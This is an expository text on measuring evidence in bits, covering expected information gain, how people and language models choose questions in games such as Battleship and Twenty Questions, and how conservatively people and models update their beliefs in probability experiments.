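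Conditional likelihoods also correct for selective reporting. Suppose a coin lands on one side two thirds of the time, but we don't know which side. Someone tosses it ten times and truthfully reports three heads. If they decided in advance which three tosses to report, each head gives 1 bit in favour of the heads-biased coin, for a total of 3 bits. If they instead report three heads whenever they get at least three, the probability of that report is 0.997 if the coin favours heads and 0.701 if it favours tails, so the same report gives only 0.51 bits.

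Copying, summarising or retelling evidence can't increase the expected gain, provided each version depends only on the one before. *Bayesian Effective Dimension from Information Growth* (Banerjee, 2025) states this rule, which is called the data-processing inequality. A good summary may lose none of the gain. For example, the number of heads contains everything that a series of independent tosses can reveal about the coin's bias.

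### The most an observation can be expected to give

The expected gain from an observation can't exceed the observation's own entropy. To see why, write H(H, E) for the entropy of the combined list of every hypothesis paired with every result. Splitting that list in either order gives the same total:

H(H, E) = H(E) + H(H | E) = H(H) + H(E | H).

Here H(H | E) is the average uncertainty about the hypothesis once the result is known, and H(E | H) is the average uncertainty about the result once the hypothesis is known. Rearranging gives

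I(H; E) = H(H) − H(H | E) = H(E) − H(E | H).

The expected gain is at most H(E), because H(E | H) can't be negative. A yes-or-no observation therefore has an expected gain of at most 1 bit. The mechanic's first test has an expected gain of only 0.124 bits. Its result has an entropy of 0.896 bits, but the test is noisy, so 0.772 bits of that would remain even if the mechanic knew the cause.

The limit applies to the average and not to a single result. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, and one of them predicts that the answer to some question will be "yes", while the other 1,023 predict "no". The prior entropy is 10 bits. A "yes" removes all of them at once, ten times the limit for a yes-or-no answer. But a "yes" has only one chance in 1,024. A "no" excludes one hypothesis and removes log2 (1,024/1,023) ≈ 0.0014 bits. The expected gain is

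1/1,024 × 10 + 1,023/1,024 × 0.0014 ≈ 0.0098 + 0.0014 = 0.011 bits.

The expected gain equals the entropy of the answer, since the answer contains no noise. A question whose answer is "yes" under half of the hypotheses has an expected gain of 1 bit, about 90 times as much as a question that tests a single hypothesis. Ten questions that each split the remaining hypotheses in half always find the right one, while testing the hypotheses one by one takes about 512 questions on average.

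Reporting only the "yes" answers makes the one-by-one method look very efficient, with 10 bits from a single question. A fair account also includes the hundreds of questions that gave almost no information.

### Diminishing returns

In that search, the expected gain per question increases as the list shrinks, from 0.011 bits at the start to 1 bit when two hypotheses are left. By contrast, when the same kind of observation is repeated, the expected gain never increases from one observation to the next, provided the observations are independent once the true hypothesis is known. This is because the noise is the same on average each time, and earlier observations never make the next one less predictable on average.

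If a coin's bias p has a uniform prior from 0 to 1, the first toss is equally likely to land either way, so it has a surprisal of 1 bit. Most of that is noise, because someone who knew p would still face an uncertainty of −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2 (1 − p) about the toss, which averages 1/(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.721 bits over all values of p. The toss therefore gives only 0.279 bits about the bias. After one head, the probability of another is 2/3, so the next toss has an entropy of 0.918 bits and an expected gain of 0.918 − 0.721 = 0.197 bits. The third toss has an expected gain of 0.153 bits.

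| Tosses | Expected total surprisal (bits) | Expected total gain about the bias (bits) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 28% |
| 10 | 8.45 | 1.23 | 15% |
| 100 | 74.9 | 2.74 | 3.7% |
| 1,000 | 725.7 | 4.38 | 0.6% |

The gain grows with the logarithm of the number of tosses. After n tosses, an estimate of the bias typically has an error proportional to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of tosses halves the range of plausible values, a gain of 1 bit. Clarke and Barron (1990), in *Information-theoretic asymptotics of Bayes methods*, showed more generally that for a model with d unknown parameters, the divergence between the true distribution of n observations and the Bayesian learner's forecast approaches (d/2) log n plus a constant. This divergence is the learner's expected extra surprisal from not knowing the parameters. Averaged over the prior, it is also the expected information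 gain about them.

Banerjee gives the constant and sufficient conditions for the formula. In bits, for one parameter θ with prior density π(θ), it reads

expected gain ≈ 1/2 log2 n − 1/2 log2 (2πe) + average of [1/2 log2 J(θ) − log2 π(θ)],

where the π in 2πe is the usual 3.14159 and J is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probabilities of the data respond to a small change in the parameter. For the coin, J is 1/[p(1 − p)] and the constant works out at −0.60 bits. The formula then gives 2.72 bits for 100 tosses, close to the exact 2.74. Strictly, the uniform prior breaks one of the conditions, because J becomes infinite at biases of 0 and 1, but here this does no visible harm.

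Banerjee also uses the formula in reverse, dividing the expected gain by 1/2 log n to find how many parameters' worth of learning has taken place. The result for the coin is 0.82 after 100 tosses and slowly approaches 1. For a model with thousands of coefficients, the result can be far below the number of coefficients when the data provide little information about most of them.

Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, describe a "law of diminishing returns" in which data accumulate in proportion to time, but a shrinking fraction of the information in them helps to predict the future. For a model with K parameters, the Nth observation adds about 0.72 × K/N bits of predictive information. The coin has one parameter, so its hundredth toss adds about 0.007 bits.

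The amount learned doesn't always grow logarithmically. Bialek and colleagues simulated three chains of a billion spins, tiny magnets that point up or down, and measured the part of the entropy that reflects a learnable pattern. In a chain with one fixed strength of interaction between neighbours, this part stayed constant over longer stretches because there was nothing further to learn. When they reset the strength at random every 400,000 spins, it grew logarithmically, as for the coin. When they also let distant spins interact, with many different strengths, it grew as a power of the length, which is much faster. They suggest that language may belong to this third class. For a finite list of hypotheses, the expected total levels off because it can't exceed the prior entropy.

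Weight of evidence has no such limit and grows in proportion to the number of observations. *E-Values, Bayes Risk, Dual Role of Markov's Inequality* (2026) gives the formula for comparing a specific hypothesis with a rival that has unknown parameters. Suppose the coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time, and we compare the hypothesis that it is fair with the hypothesis that it has some unknown bias, using a uniform prior over the bias. Each toss contributes on average 0.278 bits against fairness, which is the KL divergence of the 80-per-cent coin from a fair one. We then subtract a penalty for not knowing the bias in advance, which grows only as half of log2 n after n tosses. The expected weight is 27.8 − 2.6 = 25.2 bits after 100 tosses and 278.1 − 4.3 = 273.8 bits after 1,000.

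The 2.6 bits subtracted after 100 tosses are also the expected gain towards the true bias. So the tosses give about 25 bits of evidence that the coin is unfair, but only 2.6 bits about how unfair it is.

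## Scoring the questions a learner asks

When a learner chooses what to observe, an evaluator can score that choice separately from the learner's conclusion. A fair score compares the question's expected information gain with that of the best available question. The gain from the actual answer is a poor guide, because bad questions sometimes get informative answers by luck.

### A guessing game with 16 items

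Suppose someone secretly picks one of 16 equally likely items, and a player tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions that are always answered truthfully. The prior entropy is log2 16 = 4 bits. Each possible answer to a question would leave a posterior with its own entropy. The question's score is the average reduction from the prior entropy, weighted by the probability of each answer.

| Question | Answer | Probability | Items left | Entropy reduction (bits) |
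|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is it one of the first eight?" | Yes | 1/2 | 8 | 1 |
| | No | 1/2 | 8 | 1 |
| "Is it item 5?" | Yes | 1/16 | 1 | 4 |
| | No | 15/16 | 15 | 0.093 |

Suppose a learner is trying to identify one of 16 equally likely items. A question that halves the set has an expected gain of 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no question. Asking about a single item has an expected gain of 1/16 × 4 + 15/16 × 0.093 ≈ 0.34 bits, or 34 per cent of that maximum.

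The most information a question can give depends on which answers the rules allow. "Which item is it?" would give all 4 bits at once. *Loose LIPS Sink Ships* (2024), a study of questions in the board game Battleship, gives the example "What is the top-left corner of the red ship?", which can be worth far more than 1 bit. Scores are comparable only between players who are allowed to ask the same kinds of question.

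The score also depends on whose probabilities are used to calculate it. A player who has forgotten an earlier answer may ask the same question again. The repeated question scores 1 bit under the player's beliefs, but zero under those of an evaluator who remembers the answer. Using the player's beliefs tests only the choice of question, while using the evaluator's also penalises forgetting.

### Rival measures of a question's value

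Nelson (2005), in *Finding useful questions*, compared several measures that psychologists had proposed for the value of a question. One is probability gain, the amount by which a question is expected to raise the chance of a correct guess. Before any question, the player in the 16-item game has a 1/16 chance of guessing right. After the halving question, the chance is 1/8 whatever the answer. After "Is it item 5?", the player is certain with probability 1/16 and otherwise has to guess among 15 items, so the chance is

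1/16 × 1 + 15/16 × 1/15 = 2/16.

Both questions therefore raise the chance of a correct guess from 1/16 to 2/16, so a measure based on probability gain gives them the same score. The same is true of every yes-or-no question in this game for which both answers are possible, because the player has one guess for "yes" and one for "no", and each guess covers one item out of 16.

If the player has to guess immediately afterwards, the tie is correct, because both questions give the same chance of winning. Halving is better when the player can ask more questions before guessing. Three halving questions raise the chance of a correct guess to 8/16, while naming three items raises it only to 4/16.

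Impact is the total absolute change in the probabilities. The halving question changes each of the 16 probabilities by 1/16, for an impact of 1, while naming an item has an expected impact of 0.23. For a yes-or-no question with reliable answers, the expected impact is 4p(1 − p), where p is the probability of "yes", so impact ranks such questions in the same order as information gain. The main attraction of impact is its simplicity. Nelson showed that when there are two hypotheses and each feature is either present or absent, choosing by impact means asking about the feature whose frequency differs most between the hypotheses. Many participants in an earlier experiment reported using this rule.

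Weight of evidence is a poor score for questions, although psychologists often used a version of it called diagnosticity. Diagnosticity is the likelihood ratio in favour of whichever of two hypotheses the answer supports, averaged over the possible answers. Nelson describes a planet where 70 per cent of creatures are "gloms" and the rest are "fizos". One glom in 10,000 wears a hula hoop, and 9,999 fizos in 10,000 do. Asking about the hoop gives 0.88 bits and almost always identifies the species. One glom in 10,000 also drinks iced tea, but no fizo does. Asking about tea gives 0.00004 bits. But a "yes", which has a probability of 7 in 100,000, would prove that the creature is a glom, so its likelihood ratio is infinite. This makes the average infinite too, so the tea question has the higher diagnosticity.

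A question's usefulness for a decision depends on what the possible actions would cost. Suppose the mechanic, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 for causes A to D, must decide whether to call in a specialist before restarting the machine. The specialist costs £100 and prevents any damage. Restarting without the specialist causes £2,000 of damage if the cause is D and none otherwise, an average cost of £250. With no further information, the mechanic should therefore pay the £100.

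If the mechanic first asks "Is it D?", he needs the specialist only one time in eight, and the average cost falls to £12.50. If he asks "Is it A?" instead, a "yes" makes the specialist unnecessary, but a "no" raises the probability of D to 1/4, so he still has to pay for the specialist, and the average cost is £50. The question about D saves £87.50 and the question about A saves £50, even though the question about D provides less information (0.54 bits compared with 1 bit).

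Probability gain is the special case of usefulness in which all correct guesses are equally good and all wrong ones equally bad. When somebody knows the decision and its stakes, usefulness for that decision is the right measure. Information gain suits a learner who doesn't yet know how they will use the knowledge, or who can ask more questions before acting.

### Why the best next question may not start the best series

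Asking the question with the highest expected gain at every turn is known as a greedy strategy. It usually works well, but it isn't always the best. Suppose five causes have probabilities of 35, 17, 17, 16 and 15 per cent, and the player can ask whether the cause belongs to any chosen group. Grouping the 35 with the 15 splits the probability exactly in half and gives a full bit. One more question settles that pair, but the other three causes take one or two more, so the average is

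0.50 × 2 + 0.17 × 2 + 0.33 × 3 = 2.33 questions.

Asking first about the 35-per-cent cause alone gives only 0.93 bits. But if the answer is "no", the four remaining causes are almost equally likely, and two more questions always identify the right one. This takes an average of 0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × 3 = 2.30 questions, which is fewer than when starting with the more informative question.

The loss is much larger when observations are useful only in combination. In the earlier example of two hidden coins, a learner has to see both to know whether they match. Suppose a learner with two questions left can either look at a coin or ask a witness who is right 70 per cent of the time. The witness gives 0.12 bits and a first look at a coin gives none, so a greedy learner asks the witness, and then a second witness of the same quality. This gives 0.22 bits in total, while looking at both coins would have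 given 1 bit. An evaluator who scores one question at a time would give the better learner 0 for the first look, so a low score for a single question counts against a learner only if no later question makes up for it.

### What people choose

The best-known experiment on choosing evidence is the card task that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, K, 2 and 3. Participants say which cards they would turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 2 on the other. Only the A and the 3 can break the rule, but usually fewer than one person in ten picks just those two. Most people pick the 2, which Wason considered a mistake. According to Nelson, over decades of studies with about 1,000 participants, people picked the A most often, followed by the 2, the 3 and the K.

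Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater proposed in 1994 that participants are trying to gain information about whether the rule holds or letters and numbers are unrelated. They also assumed that As and 2s are rare. Nelson tried their model with equal probabilities for the two hypotheses, As on 22 per cent of cards, 2s on 27 per cent, and one A in ten being an exception to the rule. Those values give the following expected gains.

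| Card | What might be on the back | Probability if the rule holds | Probability if unrelated | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 90% | 27% | 0.32 |
| 2 | A | 73% | 22% | 0.20 |
| 3 | A | 3% | 22% | 0.07 |
| K | 2 | 9% | 27% | 0.04 |

Ranking the cards by how informative they are gives the same order as ranking them by popularity, so choosing the 2 looks sensible. The 3 is less informative because it probably has a K on the back whether or not the rule is true. Other researchers have disputed the model at length, and it depends on participants believing that As and 2s are rare. The matching order also doesn't show that people think in bits, because Nelson got the same order from every rival measure.

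Nelson found that the questions in other published experiments also did not separate the measures. In simulations with randomly chosen probabilities, the measures ranked two questions differently only 7 per cent of the time, but they ranked 15 questions differently more than 99 per cent of the time. Nelson then used a computer search to find questions about gloms and fizos that the measures ranked differently, and had 151 students rank them. The rankings of 32 per cent of the students matched information gain exactly, and those of 27 per cent matched probability gain, which is equivalent to impact when two hypotheses are equally likely. No student's ranking matched diagnosticity.

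Nelson, McKenzie and colleagues (2010), in *Experience matters*, separated probability gain from information gain and had people learn the probabilities from experience instead of from written percentages. Their 129 students classified pictures of plankton into two species, with feedback after every guess. The 113 who mastered the task, typically after 700 to 1,100 pictures, then did 101 more trials in which they could uncover only one of two features before guessing.

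In one version, 700 of every 1,000 specimens belonged to the common species and 300 to the rare one. One form of the first feature appeared in 72 rare specimens and no common ones. A player who checked this feature and guessed "common" whenever that form was absent would be right 772 times. One form of the second feature appeared in 399 common specimens and no rare ones. The other 601 specimens were 301 common and 300 rare, so "common" was still the best guess and the player would be right 700 times, the same as without looking. But the second feature gave 0.280 bits and the first only 0.135, because the second identified 399 specimens with certainty and left the rest almost evenly split between the two species.

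Of the students who had learned from experience, 82 per cent preferred the first feature, and the median student looked at it in 97 per cent of trials. When the same students and 85 others read the probabilities as percentages in a questionnaire, only 27 per cent preferred it. A student's choice in one format didn't predict their choice in the other. In a further experiment, two features had the same probability gain but gave 0.31 and 0.19 bits, and only 12 of 22 students preferred the more informative one.

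Probability gain therefore described the students' choices after experience much better than information gain did. But the students guessed immediately after one look, and the screen showed their running percentage of correct answers. Probability gain was the right measure for that task, so the result doesn't show how people would choose if they had several questions left.

In *Why is Toma late to school again?*, Ruggeri, Sim and Xu tested five-year-olds on a search that could continue after the first question. Children heard why a monster called Toma had been late to school on previous days, and then that Toma was late again. Two other monsters each asked a question, and the children said which of them would find out the reason first. In the first experiment, with 60 children, one group heard six different reasons for six days. A question covering three of them was worth 1 bit and a question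 about a single reason 0.65 bits, and 70 per cent chose the broader question. For the other group, Toma had overslept on five days out of eight. A question about oversleeping was worth 0.95 bits and a question covering two other reasons 0.81 bits, and 73 per cent chose the narrower question.

Two more experiments, with 54 children each, ruled out simpler strategies. In the first, 70 per cent of the children chose the more informative question even though the other was more likely to get a "yes". In the second, 72 per cent chose the more informative question even though the other named the most common reason.

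Probability gain would not have led to the same predictions in these experiments, contrary to what Ruggeri and colleagues write, because both questions in every pair have the same probability gain. With six equally likely reasons, for example, either question raises the chance of a correct guess from 1/6 to 2/6. The children's choices are therefore better evidence for information gain than the paper suggests, although impact would explain them equally well.

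Younger children did worse. In a fourth experiment with 100 children aged three to five, 66 per cent of the older half chose the more informative first question, compared with 50 per cent of the younger half, the rate expected from guessing. Of all the children who chose correctly, 69 per cent chose correctly again after the answer changed the list of possible reasons.

### Language models as questioners

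Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, compared people and language models on a version of Battleship. A "captain" looks for four hidden ships on an 8-by-8 grid and can take up to 40 shots and ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions. A partner who sees the whole board answers them. The researchers turned each question into a short program and ran it on a large sample of boards consistent with the game so far, which gave the probability p of a "yes". They assumed that a fraction ε of answers would be wrong, and calculated the expected gain as

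H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε),

where H(x) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability x. The second term removes the uncertainty that comes from mistakes. With one answer in ten wrong, the ceiling is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. Under the same error rate, naming one item out of 16 would be worth only 0.14 bits.

The 42 human participants played 126 games, and each model played 54. The last column gives the result when the model proposed up to ten questions and a program picked the one with the highest expected gain.

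| Captain | Mean expected gain (bits) | Share of the ceiling | Questions worth 0 bits | Mean gain with the best of up to ten (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.351 | 66% | 2.8% | – |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.242 | 46% | 18.5% | 0.469 |
| GPT-4o | 0.296 | 56% | 14.6% | 0.476 |
| GPT-5 | 0.470 | 89% | 0.2% | 0.499 |

GPT-5 asked more informative questions than people did, and the two weaker models asked less informative ones. The large improvement in the last column means the weaker models could produce good questions but didn't pick them out. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because each captain asked about the positions that captain had reached, and some positions leave less to find out. More informative questions alone barely improved the weaker models' play, since success also depends on how a player uses the answers.

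Grand and colleagues also tested a rule under which the captain asks a question only if it is expected to raise the chance of a hit on the next turn enough to justify waiting. This scores questions by how much they help with a decision. Llama-4-Scout had tended to use up its questions early in the game, but with this rule it spread them out, as people and GPT-5 did. The rule looks only one step ahead because exact planning over many steps is computationally intractable.

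*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) uses expected gain to choose questions in Twenty Questions when the model is given no list of possible answers. The model lists candidates, discards those that contradict earlier replies, and generates questions. A program then estimates each question's expected gain from the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" for each candidate.

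A question can have an uncertain answer and still give little information about what the learner wants to know. In the paper's example, a player is trying to identify a famous person. The answer to "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" has an entropy of 0.89 bits, but 0.88 bits would remain even if the player knew who the person was, so the question gives 0.01 bits. The answer to "Is this person European?" has an entropy of 0.97 bits, of which 0.17 would remain, so the question gives 0.80 bits.

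With 100 animals to identify, GPT-4o succeeded 45 per cent of the time when it asked its own questions and 93 per cent with the full method. When GPT-4o itself picked from the same kind of candidate questions, it succeeded 70 per cent of the time. Choosing the question with the most uncertain answer gave 88 per cent, but this shortcut did no better than the model's own questions when the task was to learn a user's film preferences.

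*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) uses expected gain both to model how people choose experiments and to choose questions for a shopping assistant. The assistant asked more informative questions than the alternatives did and was more likely to find the product the customer preferred.

Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, measured the entropy reduction that each answer actually produced. Models had 30 turns to identify one of 40 cities, which takes log2 40 = 5.32 bits. When the small model Qwen3-8B could not see the list of remaining cities, it gained 0.17 bits per turn and won 8 per cent of games. When it reasoned in writing before each question, it gained 0.41 bits per turn and won 94 per cent. Using every city as the target equally often removes much of the luck from such a score. But every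 player who finds the city gains the same 5.32 bits, so for winners, bits per turn measures little more than the number of turns.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, checked whether expected gain agrees with human judgement. People compared 200 pairs of questions from Twenty Questions without seeing the scores. They preferred the question with the higher expected gain in 76.5 per cent of all pairs, and in 86.5 per cent of the pairs where they were confident. The language models narrowed the list of candidates well at first, but their later questions often failed to separate the few that remained.

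The same study included logic puzzles that can be solved only by learning several missing facts together. No model identified the right pair of missing facts more than 40 per cent of the time, or the right three more than 20 per cent. In medical cases, where an early finding determines which test matters next, models that asked in the wrong order were less accurate even if they eventually collected every fact. Scoring each question on its own would miss both kinds of failure.

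In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) used expected gain to train a model to play Twenty Questions. They rewarded it for asking informative questions and for finding the answer. A reward for bits alone does little to encourage guessing a specific item while many remain, and their model rarely made such guesses to begin with. They therefore trained it on success first and added the reward for information later. This more than doubled the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model, but a model twice the size improved by only 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants.

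In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to imitate a program that keeps explicit probabilities and always asks the question with the highest expected gain. Before training, the model never worked out three hidden logic circuits from 18 questions, but afterwards it succeeded 93 per cent of the time. In a word-guessing game with 40 possible words, training cut the average number of attempts from 32 to 3.4. Models that imitated the program's questions did consistently better than models that imitated random ones.

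It is less clear whether this kind of training teaches a general skill. Li and colleagues found that the gains did not carry over to a type of task missing from the training, whereas Hartmann and colleagues' smaller model also improved on medical diagnosis, which it had not been trained on.

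## Scoring how people and language models update

Good questions are of little use to someone who draws the wrong conclusions from the answers. To score the conclusions, a tester gives someone evidence of known strength, records the probabilities they state before and after it, and divides the bits they moved by the bits the evidence warranted:

ratio = [log2 (odds after) − log2 (odds before)] / weight of evidence

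Updates are measured here in bits of weight of evidence, because the same evidence should shift the log-odds by the same amount whatever the starting belief. The score is the ratio of the actual shift to the correct one, so a correct update scores 1. A lower ratio means underreaction, which psychologists call conservatism, and a higher one means overreaction. A negative ratio means the belief moved the wrong way. The method works for people, language models and anything else that can state a probability.

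### Eight red chips and four blue

In the classic task, one bag holds 70 per cent red chips and 30 per cent blue, and a second bag holds the reverse. An experimenter picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back. Eight are red and four are blue. The participant then estimates the probability that the chips came from the mostly red bag.

Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by 7/3, so the four blue chips cancel four of the red ones. The remaining four red chips multiply the odds by (7/3)^4 ≈ 29.6, which is 4 × 1.222 = 4.89 bits. The correct probability is 29.6/30.6, or about 0.97.

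Someone who says 0.75 has moved from even odds to 3 to 1, a shift of 1.58 bits, or 32 per cent of the weight of evidence. Their entropy has fallen from 1 bit to 0.81, a reduction of 0.19 bits. The correct answer would have reduced it by 0.79 bits, so by this measure they have made only 24 per cent of the warranted change.

The percentages differ because equal steps in log-odds don't remove equal amounts of entropy.

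| Bit of evidence | Probability afterwards | Entropy removed by this bit |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.667 | 0.08 |
| Second | 0.800 | 0.20 |
| Third | 0.889 | 0.22 |
| Fourth | 0.941 | 0.18 |
| Fifth | 0.970 | 0.13 |

Entropy is almost flat around a probability of 0.5, so the first bit of evidence removes very little of it. Someone who starts at 0.5 and stops at 0.75 has removed less entropy per bit of evidence than the next bit would remove.

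Entropy also understates overreaction. An answer of 0.999 moves the log odds by 9.96 bits, or 204 per cent of the weight of evidence. But the entropy ratio is only 125 per cent, because nobody can remove more than the 1 bit of entropy they started with.

Neither percentage measures how many bits the error loses. We can measure that by averaging the gain towards the truth over the correct posterior, as in the apprentice example. An answer of 0.75 gains an expected 0.53 of the 0.79 bits available (67 per cent), and 0.999 gains 0.67 (85 per cent). The cautious answer therefore has the worse expected score on this evidence, even though 0.999 looks more reckless.

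### Conservatism

Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, ran three experiments on judgements of this kind and found that people usually revised their probability estimates less than Bayes' theorem prescribes. The size of the shortfall did not depend on the prior probabilities or the amount of data, but it was smaller when each item of data was less diagnostic. People learned more when the experimenters paid them according to their answers.

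One explanation for conservatism is that people understand each chip well enough but combine the chips badly. *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference* (Du Charme, 1969) instead attributes it to a bias in how people respond. The ratio alone can't distinguish these explanations, because it measures only what people report.

Caution may also be a sensible habit that people carry into the laboratory. *The importance of being conservative* proves that treating connected data as independent, or doubtful data as reliable, tends to make the posterior odds too extreme. Suppose a participant suspects that the experimenter misreports one chip in ten. The experimenter would then report red for 66 per cent of the chips from the mostly red bag and 34 per cent from the other. The 12 draws would be worth 3.83 bits instead of 4.89, so a perfect reasoner with this suspicion would have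 a ratio of 78 per cent. This would explain only part of the participants' caution, because an answer of 0.75 would be justified only if the experimenter misreported a third of the chips.

Decades of further experiments mostly agreed with Phillips and Edwards. Benjamin (2018) reviewed them in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* and concluded that "underinference is by far the dominant direction of bias". In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants learning how accurate an AI system was also updated too little. They moved in the right direction, but only half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes.

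### Weak and strong evidence

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, noticed that this literature had neglected weak signals. Benjamin's survey lists more than 500 experimental treatments with symmetric signals, and in all of them the signals were right at least 60 per cent of the time, which makes them stronger than most everyday news.

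Their own experiment had 500 participants. A computer chose one of two equally likely decks with opposite proportions of diamonds and spades. In the simplest version, the participants saw one card and stated the probability of each deck. The proportions varied so that a card could be worth anything from 0.03 bits to 4.3. Converted to bits, the curve that fitted the answers is

bits moved ≈ 0.96 × (bits warranted)^0.76.

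The exponent is below 1, so perceived strength grows more slowly than actual strength. The curve gives the following typical answers.

| Correct answer | Evidence (bits) | Typical answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.505 | 0.03 | 0.511 | 2.3 |
| 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.565 | 1.3 |
| 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 1.0 |
| 0.80 | 2.00 | 0.76 | 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 4.25 | 0.88 | 0.7 |

People overreacted to evidence worth less than about 0.83 bits and underreacted to anything stronger. Earlier experimenters had nearly always used evidence near or above that threshold, so they nearly always found underreaction, or conservatism. The pattern also fits Phillips and Edwards's observation that conservatism shrinks as each piece of evidence gets weaker.

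Augenblick and colleagues suggest that the pattern arises because people have only a rough sense of how strong a signal is. They therefore shift their estimate towards a typical strength, which makes them overestimate weak signals and underestimate strong ones. Participants who did better on a short reasoning test or had more practice at the task made smaller errors in both directions, which supports this explanation.

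For a single card worth 4.89 bits, slightly beyond the tested range, the curve gives a ratio of 66 per cent. Someone who says 0.75 after 12 chips has a ratio of 32 per cent, so misjudging strength is probably not their only mistake. A further treatment, in which participants saw three cards at once, suggests that people also underreact to the number of signals.

All of these tasks start from even odds, and with other priors the ratio can mislead. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) models people who give their prior too little weight. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure of a claim (3.17 bits), gives that prior only half its proper weight, and then hears evidence worth 1 bit in the claim's favour. They end at 1.58 + 1 = 2.58 bits, or 86 per cent. Their belief fell even though the evidence supported the claim, so their ratio is −0.58. If the evidence had counted against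 the claim, they would have fallen to 60 per cent instead of the correct 82, for a ratio of 2.58. In both cases they gave the new evidence the right weight. A tester who uses uneven priors therefore has to vary the prior and the evidence separately, and estimate a weight for each.

### Testing updates when nobody knows the right answer

Outside the laboratory, we usually don't know how strong the evidence is, so we can't calculate the ratio's denominator. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a test that needs only the stated probabilities. The test compares how much someone's beliefs moved with how much their uncertainty fell. For a Bayesian, the two must be equal on average, whatever the evidence was.

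Their main version measures movement by the squared change in probability, and uncertainty by p(1 − p). They note that KL divergence and entropy work too, which puts the test in bits. Let p be someone's current belief in a claim and q their next one. The KL divergence of an update minus its entropy reduction is the change in the average of the old surprisals, as the mechanic's test showed. Here there are only two surprisals, −log2 p for the claim and −log2 (1 − p) for its denial, and a probability of q − p moves from the denial to the claim. So

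KL − entropy reduction = (p − q) × log2 [p/(1 − p)].

The second factor is the current log-odds, which is fixed before the evidence arrives, and the first averages 0 because a Bayesian's posteriors average out to the prior. The difference therefore averages 0 at every step, and the steps can be added up:

expected sum of KL divergences = expected total entropy reduction.

If the question is eventually settled, no entropy remains, and the expected total movement equals the entropy at the start.

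Two fair coin tosses make this easy to check. The claim that both will land heads has a prior of 1/4 and an entropy of 0.811 bits. Half of the time, the first toss lands tails and the belief drops to 0, a movement of log2(4/3) = 0.415 bits. Otherwise, the belief rises to 1/2, a movement of 0.208 bits, and the second toss moves it another 1 bit, to either 0 or 1. The average total movement is 1/2 × 0.415 + 1/2 × 1.208 = 0.811 bits.

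When the average isn't zero, its sign suggests the kind of mistake. Too much movement means beliefs tend to move back towards 1/2 after leaving it, which happens when someone overreacts to evidence or neglects their prior. Too little movement means beliefs tend to keep moving away from 1/2, which happens with underreaction and confirmation bias. In a long sequence, Augenblick and Rabin's results for prior neglect and confirmation bias hold only if the bias is strong enough.

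The test can't detect an error in an update that starts from even odds, because the log-odds there are 0 and the difference is 0 whatever someone says next. A single answer of 0.75 in the bag task would therefore pass. The error shows up only when the experimenter reveals the bag. If people say 0.75 whenever the correct answer is 0.967, the two steps together average 0.66 bits of movement, while their uncertainty falls by 1 bit.

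One person's history is rarely enough to judge whether they update like a Bayesian. For a Bayesian who starts at even odds, total movement on a question that gets settled averages 1 bit and is never negative, so the chance of moving 20 bits or more is at most 5 per cent. Low movement in a single history doesn't prove that someone updates too little. If a politician will win unless they make a gaffe, each day without one can raise a Bayesian's probability of victory slightly, taking it from 50 per cent to certainty with almost no total movement.

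A person can pass the test and still have inaccurate beliefs. They may never have seen a crucial report, or their beliefs may suit a completely different situation. Adding the true outcome to the end of each history catches many of these cases, but not all.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the squared version to more than 3,000 forecasters who predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events. The forecasters' beliefs moved 20 per cent more than their uncertainty fell. Random errors in the stated probabilities also produce excess movement, but in a simulation the errors had to be implausibly large to produce that much. For prices of individual sporting events on the betting exchange Betfair, movement was close to the fall in uncertainty after the researchers removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

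Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler used the test to look for their laboratory pattern in markets. They assumed that news is weak when the outcome is far off and strong when it is near. In prices from more than 20,000 sporting events and in options on the S&P 500 share index, movement exceeded uncertainty reduction early on and tended to fall short of it near the end. These results support the same conclusion as the card experiment, but less directly, because market prices reflect attitudes to risk as well as beliefs.

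### Language models with a known correct answer

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether models learn what a user wants. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the simulated user prefers. There are 624 possible users with different preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time, which amounts to 9.3 bits of uncertainty. Five choices among three flights can remove at most 7.9 bits on average, so even a perfect reasoner will make mistakes.

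Guessing would pick the right flight 33 per cent of the time. An exact Bayesian program recommended the right flight 58 per cent of the time after one round and 81 per cent after five. People improved from 39 to 47 per cent. The eight models, which included GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro, ended between 37 and 58 per cent, and most had barely improved since the first round.

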